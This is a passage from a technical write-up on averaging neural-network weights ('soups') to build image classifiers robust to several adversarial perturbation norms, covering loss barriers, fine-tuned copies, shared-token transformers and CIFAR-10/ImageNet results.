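which are all the soups that interpolate between the two. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the mean loss at its two ends:

$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big).$$

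Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is about zero (a mode is a set of weights at which training has settled). Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used the same formula with the error rate in place of the loss. They measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on each line and treated any barrier below two percentage points as zero, to allow for noise. *Model Merging* (2026) also uses the barrier as its key measure of connectivity, and states that averaging does not hurt performance as long as both networks lie in one linearly connected region.

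The formula suits two networks that are about equally good, but it misleads when one is much worse than the other, which is the normal case in a robust soup. Under attack, a nominal network may get every image wrong while an adversarially trained one gets 44% wrong. The highest error on the line is then 100% and the mean of the ends is 72%, so the barrier comes out at 28 points even if robustness improves steadily all the way along. For such pairs it makes more sense to compare each soup with the same mixture of the two end losses:

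$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big].$$

If this stays near zero or below, the soup's loss is close to or below the weighted average of its two ingredients' losses. Either formula can use any loss, including the loss under attack, and a line may be flat in clean loss but have a barrier in robust loss.

### Why separately trained networks usually have a barrier

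Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the order of the network's weights but not the function it computes. A layer of 512 units has $512!$ such equivalent orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same ordering, so averaging their weights position by position may blend a unit that responds to fur with one that responds to wheels.

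A network with two hidden units is enough to show the damage. Let it compute

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|,$$

so that the incoming weights are $1$ and $-1$ and both outgoing weights are $1$. Exchanging the units gives incoming weights of $-1$ and $1$ and the same function. The average of the two versions has incoming weights of $0$ and $0$, and its output is zero for every $x$.

In principle, reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging would avoid the damage completely in this example, where the two networks differ only in the order of their units. But reordering helps only to the extent that each unit has a counterpart, and a network trained to withstand attacks may have learned features that a nominal network doesn't have.

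Starting both runs from the same random weights doesn't solve the problem either, although every unit then begins in the same position. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks this way, varying only the order of the training images and the random augmentation. For a tiny network on MNIST, the error rose by less than a percentage point along the line between the two trained networks' weights. For every larger network they tried, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it rose to the level of random guessing.

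They then let the two runs share more of their training. They trained one network for $k$ steps, copied it, finished training the two copies with different randomness, and measured the barrier. It shrank as $k$ grew, and it disappeared surprisingly early: after 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16, two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and after 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3 on ImageNet. (These figures are for test images. On the training images, Inception-v3 kept a barrier at every split they tried.)

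Copies that split later have less time to drift apart, which alone might have explained the result. Frankle's team therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, training each copy for the full number of steps after the split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. So the shared early training does seem to be what matters. A natural reading is that the first steps fix each unit's role and later randomness no longer changes it, though the experiment measured only the barrier, not the roles.

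A fully trained network is far past this point, so fine-tuned copies of it are good candidates for averaging. In 2020, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang found a barrier between two networks trained from random weights, but none between two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights.

For robust soups this evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because the two copies in these experiments minimised the same loss. Frankle and colleagues mention one earlier case in which the training data differed. Nagarajan and Kolter trained small networks from the same starting point on separate parts of MNIST and found that test error stayed constant along the straight line between their weights. Copies trained against different attacks differ in more than their images, and clean test error does not measure how they perform under attack.

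### When averaging weights is nearly the same as averaging outputs

There is also a simple argument for averaging that does not mention units or barriers. Take networks $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ with mixing weights $w_i$ that sum to one, let $\bar\theta = \sum_i w_i\theta_i$ be their soup, and write each network as the soup plus a displacement, $\theta_i = \bar\theta + d_i$. If the displacements are small, each network's output is approximately

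$$f(\theta_i, x) \approx f(\bar\theta, x) + \nabla_\theta f(\bar\theta, x) \cdot d_i.$$

Multiply each of these by $w_i$ and add them up. The displacements satisfy $\sum_i w_i d_i = \bar\theta - \bar\theta = 0$, so the gradient terms cancel, leaving

$$\sum_i w_i f(\theta_i, x) \approx f(\bar\theta, x).$$

The left side is the ensemble and the right side is the soup. To first order, then, averaging the weights of nearby networks does the same as averaging their outputs, at the cost of a single forward pass. For two networks a distance $\Delta = \theta_2 - \theta_1$ apart, the largest term that the approximation drops is

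$$\text{ensemble} - \text{soup} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} H \Delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of a class score with respect to the weights. The gap therefore grows with the square of the distance.

The small network from earlier computes $abx$ from two weights $a$ and $b$. If two copies have weights $(1,1)$ and $(1.1, 1.1)$, their ensemble computes $1.105x$ and their soup computes $1.1025x$, a negligible difference. If the weights are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the ensemble computes $x$ and the soup computes zero. The second pair is 20 times as far apart, and the gap between its ensemble and soup is 400 times as large.

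The approximation fails when the networks are too far apart or when the scores bend sharply along the line between them. Distance alone doesn't determine whether it fails, because a network may be almost linear in some directions of weight space and strongly curved in others. Units that are active for an image in one network and inactive in the other also make the approximation less accurate, since the output has a kink wherever a unit switches on. In the $|x|$ example, each unit is active in only one of the two networks for every input except zero.

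For a robust soup, the approximation to the ensemble also has to hold on attacked images. An attacker who knows the soup's weights searches for images on which the soup fails, and these may well include images on which it disagrees with the ensemble. A soup could match the ensemble on almost every ordinary photograph and still be weaker under attack, so its robustness has to be tested by attacking the soup itself.

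Even a perfect approximation would not make a soup of a nominal and a robust network robust, because the ensemble has its own weakness. Suppose that on some attacked image the robust network still gives the right class a probability of 0.6 and a wrong class 0.4, while the nominal network gives the wrong class a probability of 1. An ensemble with weight $\beta$ on the nominal network chooses the right class only if

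$$0.6\,(1-\beta) > 0.4\,(1-\beta) + \beta,$$

which requires $\beta < 1/6$. The best one can expect from such a mixture is a smooth exchange of robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

### Barriers between nominal and robust networks

Independently trained networks do much worse than that. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, studied three kinds of pair on CIFAR-10: two nominal networks, a nominal network and an adversarially trained one, and two adversarially trained networks. They joined each pair with a curve through weight space and trained the curve so that the networks along it had low clean loss. They attacked nine networks on each curve with ten steps of projected gradient descent, at an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

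For every pair of networks, the robust loss had a barrier along the curve but the clean loss did not. The barrier was more pronounced when at least one of the two networks was adversarially trained. Even when both were robust, the networks along the curve were less robust than either of them, though just as good on clean images.

Zhao and colleagues seem to go too far when they interpret the barrier between nominal and robust networks as geometric evidence that robustness always involves a trade-off. They had trained the curves only on clean images, which did nothing to keep the middle robust. When they trained the connecting curve on attacked images instead, they could find a robust path between two networks of the same type. The experiment also didn't directly test averaging, which follows the straight line. But a trained curve can bend around obstacles that a straight line can't avoid,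 so the barriers they found are a bad sign for soups of independently trained networks.

They also offer an explanation of what goes wrong in the middle. For a small change $\delta$ to an image, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_x\, \delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H_x$ the matrix of second derivatives, both with respect to the image. Let $\lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of $H_x$, which measures how sharply the loss can bend. If $g$ points in the direction of sharpest bending, an attacker with an $l_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\| + \frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda$. Zhao's team measured $\lambda$ along their curves and found that it rose and fell closely with the robust loss. The networks in the middle thus classify the original images well, but their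 loss changes steeply just beside those images, where an attacker looks. A clean test will not detect this.

The direct test of averaging comes from Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*. They trained two copies of ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, on ImageNet, one nominally and the other against $l_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 4/255. They then averaged the two, giving weight $\beta$ to the nominal network:

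| Weight $\beta$ on the nominal network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (adversarially trained) | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| 0.1 | 28.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.8 | 43.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| 1 (nominal) | 82.6% | 0.0% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the network halfway between has effectively lost its ability to classify ImageNet images. Mixing harms the robust network more than the nominal one. Averaging in the nominal weights at 10% lowers the robust network's clean accuracy by 48 points, whereas averaging in the robust weights at 10% lowers the nominal network's by only four, and no mixture of the two is useful.

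The outputs of such networks combine without difficulty. An ensemble of a nominal and an adversarially trained ViT-B16 had a clean accuracy of 82.86%, slightly above that of the nominal network alone. The two networks therefore compute compatible functions, and the difficulty in averaging their weights comes from how the weights encode those functions.

The table covers a single pair of networks that differed in both training run and objective, so we cannot tell from it which difference ruined the average. In another experiment, Croce and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a robust ViT-B16 on unperturbed images and averaged the copy with the original. As the weighting shifted from one network to the other, clean accuracy and robust accuracy traded off smoothly. These two networks' objectives differed as much as those in the table, but the networks shared a starting point, so different objectives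 alone do not prevent averaging.

### Fine-tuning copies of one robust network

The first remedy is therefore to train one robust network in full and derive the others from it. Here $\theta_p$ denotes the weights of a network adversarially trained for norm $p$, and $\theta_{p \to q}$ denotes the weights of that network after a short period of fine-tuning for norm $q$. If the first network is $\theta_\infty$, the ingredients of a soup may be $\theta_\infty$ itself, $\theta_{\infty\to2}$, $\theta_{\infty\to1}$ and $\theta_{\infty\to\text{nominal}}$.

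This only makes sense if a short fine-tuning can change which attacks a network resists. Croce and Hein showed that it can, using three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The table gives their results for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 and XCiT-S on ImageNet, where the $l_2$ budget was 2.

| Network | Clean | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | $l_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\theta_\infty$ | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
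| CIFAR-10, $\theta_{\infty\to2}$ | 92.8% | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\theta_{\infty\to1}$ | 92.4% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, $\theta_2$ | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\theta_{2\to\infty}$ | 92.3% | 58.5% | 73.5% | 11.4% |
| ImageNet, $\theta_\infty$ | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet, $\theta_{\infty\to2}$ | 71.5% | 35.9% | 51.4% | 9.5% |
| ImageNet, $\theta_{\infty\to1}$ | 65.8% | 25.2% | 47.1% | 33.9% |

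Three epochs of fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against $l_1$ attacks from 8.1% to 70.2%. This is ten points above the best earlier result, although the earlier network was smaller and had less training data. Against $l_2$ attacks, the fine-tuned copy came within two points of a network trained for $l_2$ from scratch. The $l_\infty$ norm was harder, and the copy fine-tuned from $\theta_2$ stayed seven points below the network trained for $l_\infty$ in full. This is a reason to choose $\theta_\infty$ as the common starting point.

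The table also shows why fine-tuning one network for each norm in turn isn't enough. The copy that gained 62 points against $l_1$ lost 32 against $l_\infty$. Fine-tuning increases robustness in one norm but reduces it in another, and combining the copies has to recover what each lost.

Croce and Hein set the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to 0.05 or 0.01 on CIFAR-10, whichever worked better, and divided it by ten at the start of each later epoch. On ImageNet they began at 0.01, or at 0.0005 for XCiT-S, and divided the rate by ten after each third of the single epoch. An ImageNet epoch took about six hours for $l_\infty$ or $l_2$ and 20 hours for $l_1$, where the attack needs more steps to find good perturbations.

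For their soups, Croce and colleagues fine-tuned for somewhat longer:

- On CIFAR-10 they trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs in one norm and then fine-tuned each copy for 10. The learning rate climbed to a peak during the first tenth of the fine-tuning and then fell along a cosine curve. The peak was 0.1 for all but one pair of norms, the same rate at which the full training had begun.
- On ImageNet they trained ViT-B16 for 300 epochs and fine-tuned each copy for a third of an epoch, one epoch or three. They cut the base learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ because the copies then became more robust in the new norm.

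A three-epoch copy adds 1% to the number of ImageNet epochs, but an $l_1$ copy needs more compute per epoch because its attack takes 20 steps per image, while the attacks for the other norms take two.

The copies' shared robust starting point seems to matter more for averaging than how briefly they are fine-tuned. Within the range that Croce and colleagues tried on ImageNet, longer fine-tuning generally improved the soups, because the ingredients themselves were better. If averaging worked only because the copies had hardly moved, longer fine-tuning should have made the soups worse. In a later experiment, they fine-tuned the nominal copy for 100 epochs and could still combine it with the robust ones. On CIFAR-10, they used a fairly high peak learning rate of 0.1. There must be some limit, since copies far enough apart will violate the first-order approximation, but these experiments did not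 reach it.

### Why the starting network has to be robust

Croce and colleagues report that short fine-tuning works badly when it starts from a nominal network. This is inconvenient, because good nominal networks are freely available and adversarial training takes a lot of compute. The evidence comes from Croce and Hein, who fine-tuned an 18-layer nominal network with E-AT for three epochs. Its clean accuracy and union accuracy were both significantly lower than those of networks that were robust at the start.

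Even after 15 epochs, the nominal network had a lower union accuracy than networks that started out robust, and its clean accuracy still dropped a lot. A network that started with $l_\infty$ robustness reached a union accuracy of 43.2% in 15 epochs, nearly the same as the 43.3% from full training with MAX. The initial robustness need not be to one of the three norms, since E-AT also worked on networks trained against perceptual attacks, which limit how different an image looks rather than how much its pixel values change.

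In the one report to the contrary, Jeddi and colleagues claimed in 2020 that ten epochs of fine-tuning could make a nominal network robust. Croce and Hein point out that Jeddi and colleagues tested this with a single run of 20-step projected gradient descent, and weak attacks like this have made many defences look more robust than they were. But Croce and Hein's own test used two norms at once, which is harder than the single norm a soup ingredient has to learn. A nominal network might do somewhat better with one norm, though probably not well enough.

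A likely reason for the difference is that robust networks share features whatever norm they trained on, while nominal networks rely on features that any attacker can manipulate. Rebuffi and colleagues found that even at the first layer, the filters of an adversarially trained transformer respond mostly to patterns of light and dark, while those of a nominally trained one depend more on colour. If that is right, a nominal network must replace much of what it has learned before it can resist any attack, which takes more than a few epochs. Going from robust to nominal is easier because the robust features remain useful on clean images and the network only has to add the fragile ones.

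### Sharing every weight except one token

The second remedy is to train a single network in which almost nothing needs averaging. It grew out of AdvProp, a method Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019 to raise accuracy on clean images by also training on attacked ones. Training an ordinary network on both kinds of image often lowered that accuracy instead. Xie's team blamed the batch normalization layers, which rescale their inputs using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. If clean and attacked images have different statistics, one set of estimates fits neither, so AdvProp keeps a separate set of these layers for each kind of image.

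Rebuffi and colleagues showed that sharing the batch statistics does not cause the loss of robustness. AdvProp also duplicates each normalization layer's learned scale and offset, and a ResNet-50 that shared the statistics but duplicated the scales and offsets was as robust as AdvProp. With normalization layers that use no batch statistics, a fully shared network still lost robustness, and duplicating the scales and offsets restored it. The network needs a few separate weights for each kind of image, and it hardly matters where in the network they are.

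In a vision transformer, very few weights are enough. ViT-B16 cuts an image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a classification token, which is the same for every image and is learned in training like any other weight. The tokens then pass through a series of layers, where each token can draw information from the others. In this version of the network, the final classifier uses the average of the image tokens and ignores the classification token, which can therefore affect the answer only by changing how the network processes the image tokens.

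Rebuffi's team gave the network two classification tokens, $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$, and let clean and attacked images share the remaining weights $\psi$. They trained all of it from scratch for 300 epochs on the loss

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\, \psi, \phi_{\text{clean}}),\, y\big) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\, \psi, \phi_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big).$$

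Here $\alpha$ sets how much the clean images count in training. After training, the network runs in clean mode with the first token and in robust mode with the second. The second token adds only 768 weights to 86 million. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the results on ImageNet were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal training | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 76.88% | 56.19% |
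| Both kinds of image, all weights shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Two tokens, clean mode | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Two tokens, robust mode | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Without the second token, the network had no robustness, even though half of its training loss came from attacked images. With it, swapping one token's 768 numbers for the other's turned a very accurate network with no robustness into a fairly robust one. Duplicating larger parts of the network, up to 591,000 weights, changed accuracy and robustness by less than a percentage point.

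The attack used in training has to be reasonably strong. With one-step attacks, clean accuracy fell below that of nominal training, and robust mode had no robustness. Two steps of projected gradient descent gave the figures above, and five steps added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy.

The best setting was $\alpha = 0.4$. Clean accuracy in clean mode rose to 83.76%, 1.12 points above nominal training. Robust accuracy in robust mode rose to 52.19%, still four points below pure adversarial training. Under a stronger mixture of attacks, it fell to 49.55%, compared with 54.15% for pure adversarial training. Neither mode achieves both accuracies, because clean accuracy in robust mode is only 78.25% and clean mode offers practically no protection against attacks.

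A user would thus have to know in advance whether an image has been tampered with, which defeats the purpose. Averaging the two tokens removes the need to choose. The soup is a single network with the classification token

$$\phi_\beta = \beta\,\phi_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}.$$

As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1, robust accuracy declines smoothly, while clean accuracy climbs from 78.25% to 81.49% at $\beta = 0.5$, 83.05% at $\beta = 0.7$ and 83.76% at $\beta = 1$. Accuracy does not collapse anywhere between the endpoints, whereas it does with the two independent transformers. Soups made with the larger duplicated parts behaved the same way.

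An ensemble of the two modes performs better than the soup. It runs the network twice, once with each token, and averages the predicted probabilities. With equal weights, its clean accuracy is 83.24%, compared with 81.49% for the soup. The two may not be equally robust at those weights, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that across the whole range of mixtures, the ensemble offers the better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. However, it takes twice the computation for every image, and the soup comes close to its performance while running the network only once. Some soups of these tokens also do better than either mode on shifted versions of ImageNet.

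The second remedy is more limited than the first because it is a form of joint training. The two tokens and the shared weights train together on clean and attacked images, and the averaging only makes the result adjustable. The remedy also mixes a clean mode with only one kind of attack. Rebuffi's team tried $l_2$ attacks in place of $l_\infty$, but they did not combine tokens for several norms in one network. Copies fine-tuned from one robust network never need to train on two threats at once, and researchers can add another copy when a new threat appears.

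Nobody has a good explanation for why the tokens average so well. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that sharing the other weights makes it possible, which fits with the importance of a shared starting point, but they say they have no theory for this. The first-order argument doesn't obviously apply, because the two tokens are nearly at right angles (their cosine is 0.14) and so, by that measure, not close together. Rebuffi and colleagues also can't explain why the values of 768 extra weights should change robust accuracy from zero to about 50%.

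## Soups of classifiers robust to different norms

Croce and colleagues averaged the weights of copies of one robust network fine-tuned for different norms. On CIFAR-10, their best soup withstood attacks in all three norms on 42.0% of the test images, although no stage of training had used more than one norm at a time. Joint training with MAX, which trains on the strongest of the three attacks for each image, reached 47.2%. The soup is less robust, but anyone with the individual networks can change its balance between the norms without retraining.

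### A linear example

Averaging two classifiers, each vulnerable to a different kind of attack, can produce one that resists both. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how.

A linear classifier with weights $w$ gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, and predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ otherwise. An attacker may add any change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon_p$ (to keep things simple, the input values have no upper or lower limit). If the correct label is $+1$, the lowest score the attacker can reach is the worst-case margin

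$$m_p(w) = \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon_p} w \cdot (x+\delta) = w \cdot x - \varepsilon_p \|w\|_q,$$

and the classifier withstands every permitted change if this margin is positive. Here $\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm of the attacker's norm. For an $l_\infty$ attacker it is the $l_1$ norm of the weights, since someone who can shift every value by $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For an $l_1$ attacker it is the $l_\infty$ norm, since someone with a fixed total to spend does best to put it all on the value with the largest weight.

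Let $x = (1,\, 0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0.5)$ with label $+1$, and let the budgets be 0.7 for $l_\infty$ and 1.2 for $l_1$. All three classifiers below give the unperturbed input a score of 1.

| Classifier | Weights | $\|w\|_1$ | $\|w\|_\infty$ | $l_\infty$ margin | $l_1$ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| $v$ | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
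| Average | (0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The classifier $u$ relies on a single value. An $l_\infty$ attacker can't shift that value far enough, but an $l_1$ attacker can use the whole budget on it. The classifier $v$ spreads its weight over four values, which makes it robust to the $l_1$ attack but vulnerable to the $l_\infty$ one. Their average withstands both attacks, though its margin against each is smaller than that of the ingredient robust to that attack.

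The proportions don't have to be equal. If $v$ makes up a fraction $t$ of the mixture, the margins are $0.3 - 0.42t$ against $l_\infty$ and $-0.2 + 0.72t$ against $l_1$. Both are positive for any $t$ between about 0.28 and 0.71.

This works because the margin is concave in $w$. The score $w \cdot x$ is linear in the weights, and any norm obeys the triangle inequality,

$$\|(1-t)u + tv\|_q \le (1-t)\|u\|_q + t\|v\|_q \qquad (0 \le t \le 1),$$

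so subtracting $\varepsilon_p$ times the norm from the score gives

$$m_p\big((1-t)u + tv\big) \ge (1-t)\,m_p(u) + t\,m_p(v).$$

So in each norm, the soup's margin is at least the weighted average of its ingredients' margins. In the example it equals this average, because no weight is negative and the first weight is never smaller than the others. It would be higher if, for example, the two classifiers put weights of opposite sign on a useless value, because these would cancel in the average. With more than two classes, the margin is the smallest lead of the correct class over any other, and the argument still holds because the minimum of several concave functions is concave.

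It follows that if both ingredients withstand an attack on some image, every soup that interpolates between them does too. If each ingredient withstands only one of two attacks, the outcome depends on the size of the margins. Let $u$ have margins $a$ and $-b$ against the two attacks and $v$ have margins $-c$ and $d$, with all four letters positive. The inequality guarantees a soup that resists both whenever some $t$ lies above $b/(b+d)$ and below $a/(a+c)$, which is possible exactly when

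$$ad > bc.$$

In the example, $ad$ is 0.156, well above $bc$ at 0.024. With budgets of 0.9 and 1.5 instead, the margins would be 0.1 and −0.5 for $u$ and −0.44 and 0.4 for $v$. Then $ad$ would be 0.04 and $bc$ would be 0.22, so no mixture of $u$ and $v$ would resist both attacks. The equal average would resist neither, with margins of −0.17 and −0.05.

Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee applies to one image at a time. The values of $t$ that work for one image may not work for another, but a soup has to use the same $t$ for all of them. Its union accuracy over a test set could therefore be low even if every image had some $t$ that worked.

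### Why deep networks have no such guarantee

The dual-norm formula requires the score to be linear in the input, but concavity requires only that it be linear in the weights. For any fixed change $\delta$, the score of $x+\delta$ is then a linear function of the weights, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Deep networks don't meet even this weaker condition, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next.

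The guarantee fails even for the tiny network that computes $abx$ from two weights. Let the input be $x = 1$ with label $+1$, and let an attacker change it by up to 0.5. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both resist the attack with a worst-case margin of 0.5, but their average $(0,0)$ has a margin of zero, so the soup is not robust. Similarly, when Rebuffi and colleagues averaged a full-scale nominal transformer and a robust one from separate training runs, the result could barely classify unperturbed images.

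According to *BUMP* (2026), Ainsworth and colleagues found in 2023 that permuting one network's hidden units to align them with another's could reduce the loss barrier between the two to zero. They measured this on particular pairs of networks, so it isn't guaranteed for others.

Averaging is more promising for fine-tuned copies of a single network. If the copies are close enough for the first-order approximation to hold, the network's scores are nearly linear in the weights along the line between them. If the approximation also holds on attacked images, the soup's worst-case margin should be at least roughly the weighted average of the ingredients' worst-case margins.

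### How the experiments worked

In the experiments on $l_p$ attacks, Croce and colleagues mostly kept all the mixing weights between zero and one.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | WideResNet-28-10 | ViT-B16, ResNet-50 |
| Norm of the starting network | $l_\infty$, $l_2$ or $l_1$ | $l_\infty$ |
| Length of fine-tuning | 10 epochs | 1/3, 1 or 3 epochs for ViT-B16; 1 for ResNet-50 |
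| $l_\infty$ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| $l_2$ budget | 128/255 | 4 |
| $l_1$ budget | 12 | 255 |
| Test images | 10,000 (1,000 for soups of three) | 5,000 |

On CIFAR-10 they trained one network in full for each of the three norms, then fine-tuned each one separately for the other two, giving nine networks in total. At every stage they kept the version that was most robust on a separate validation set.

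Croce and colleagues attacked the soups with automatic PGD. They used cross-entropy as the loss for $l_1$, and for $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ they used a loss that does not change when the network's scores are rescaled. These attacks rely on gradients, so they would miss a weakness that only a gradient-free attack can find.

The baselines were MAX and SAT (which picks one norm at random for each batch). Croce and colleagues fine-tuned both from the same robust networks the soups started from, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The comparison is therefore fair on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is fair to the baselines only when the soup's ingredients were also fine-tuned for one epoch, not three.

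### Soups of two networks

For each pair of norms $p$ and $q$, Croce and colleagues measured both robust accuracies of the soups

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_p + \alpha\,\theta_{p \to q}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and then did the same with the two norms exchanged, starting from $\theta_q$. On CIFAR-10 this gives six families of soups, and in all of them the trade-off was smooth. Going from $\theta_\infty$ to $\theta_{\infty\to1}$, for example, accuracy under $l_\infty$ attacks fell gradually while accuracy under $l_1$ attacks rose. The network did not collapse at any value of $\alpha$.

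The results were similar for ViT-B16 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues combined $\theta_\infty$ with each of its copies, and also combined the copies $\theta_{\infty\to2}$ and $\theta_{\infty\to1}$ with each other. This last soup also worked, though it was a slightly harder test because it left out the starting network and the two copies had moved away from that network in different directions.

If we plot every soup as a point, with one robust accuracy on each axis, the points of a family form a curve, or front. A jointly trained network that lies above this front has more robustness in one norm than a soup that matches it in the other. How the soups compare with MAX and SAT depends on the pair of norms:

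- For $l_\infty$ and $l_1$, both MAX and SAT lie above the front of the soups.
- For $l_\infty$ and $l_2$, and for $l_2$ and $l_1$, they are about level with it.

For the pairs that include $l_2$, some intermediate soups were more robust to a norm than the network specialised for that norm. Croce and colleagues take the result for $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ as a hint that the more two attacks differ, the harder it is to preserve high robustness to both. Jiang and Singh likewise call $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ the key trade-off pair at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets.

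A rough calculation with figures from Croce and Hein shows how much harder this pair may be. They fine-tuned a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, for single norms and also jointly with E-AT, which alternates between $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ attacks. They did not average any of the results. But suppose somebody did, and the accuracies of the soups moved in a straight line from those of one ingredient to those of the other:

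| Network | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | $l_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fine-tuning with E-AT | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% |
| Straight line from $\theta_\infty$ to $\theta_{\infty\to2}$ | 54.3% | 75.0% | – |
| Straight line from $\theta_\infty$ to $\theta_{\infty\to1}$ | 54.3% | – | 30.2% |

To match joint training at the same $l_\infty$ accuracy, the soup with the $l_2$ copy would have to score about three points above the straight line, and the soup with the $l_1$ copy 28 points above it. Real soups may well score above the line, as the linear example suggests they can, but a 28-point gain from plain averaging seems unlikely.

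MAX and SAT each give one point on the plot, and MAX's point favours the norm that is harder to defend against. Changing how often SAT picks each norm would move its point, but every new setting requires another training run.

### Soups of three networks

With three ingredients, the soups fill a triangle instead of a line:

$$w_1\,\theta_\infty + w_2\,\theta_{\infty\to2} + w_3\,\theta_{\infty\to1}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 1.$$

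Croce and colleagues let each mixing weight be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with the weights summing to 1. Of the 21 possible combinations, three are the ingredients themselves, 12 mix two ingredients, and six mix all three. They repeated this on CIFAR-10 with $\theta_2$ and with $\theta_1$ as the starting network, so they tested 63 networks in total after training nine.

The accuracies changed smoothly across the triangle, whichever norm the starting network was robust to. Robustness to $l_2$ attacks was highest inside the triangle rather than at the $l_2$ network's corner. Union accuracy was highest on the side between the $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ networks, where the $l_2$ network's mixing weight is zero.

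The best soup against all three attacks had no $l_2$ ingredient. This agrees with the convex hull argument behind E-AT, by which robustness to $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ should roughly cover $l_2$ at the CIFAR-10 budgets. It also makes sense because union accuracy is limited by the lowest of the three robust accuracies, which is nearly always the one for $l_\infty$ or $l_1$. Giving weight to an $l_2$-robust ingredient takes weight away from the ingredients that defend against those two attacks.

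Croce and colleagues report similar observations on ImageNet, for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B16 with one epoch of fine-tuning. They show these accuracies only as colour maps, so it is hard to tell exactly how the soups compare with joint training. The hull argument doesn't cover the ImageNet $l_2$ budget, so if the same recipe works there, its success would need another explanation.

The best proportions probably also differ between datasets. Croce and Hein found that $l_\infty$ is the hardest of the three norms on CIFAR-10, but $l_1$ is the hardest on ImageNet. If we again assume that accuracy changes linearly with the proportions, their WideResNet-70-16 would have equal $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ accuracy with about 61% of the weight on the $l_1$ copy. XCiT-S on ImageNet would need about 82%.

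A different starting network might also help on ImageNet. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned ResNet-50 jointly for one epoch, they got a union accuracy of 23.1% starting from an $l_2$ network, and 21.7% and 22.6% starting from two $l_\infty$ networks. Croce and colleagues made their ImageNet soups only from $l_\infty$ networks.

### The gap to joint training

The best CIFAR-10 soup had a union accuracy of 42.0%, against 47.2% for MAX. Croce and colleagues describe the soup's accuracy as competitive. The table compares it with other results for the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10. All but the two marked rows come from Croce and Hein, who trained from random weights for 30 epochs.

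| Network | Union accuracy |
|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ training only | 9.1% |
| $l_1$ training only | 30.7% |
| $l_2$ training only | 31.3% |
| Best soup (Croce and colleagues) | 42.0% |
| AVG | 45.1% |
| SAT | 45.7% |
| E-AT | 46.4% |
| MSD | 46.9% |
| MAX, 10 epochs of fine-tuning (Croce and colleagues) | 47.2% |
| MAX, full training | 47.4% |

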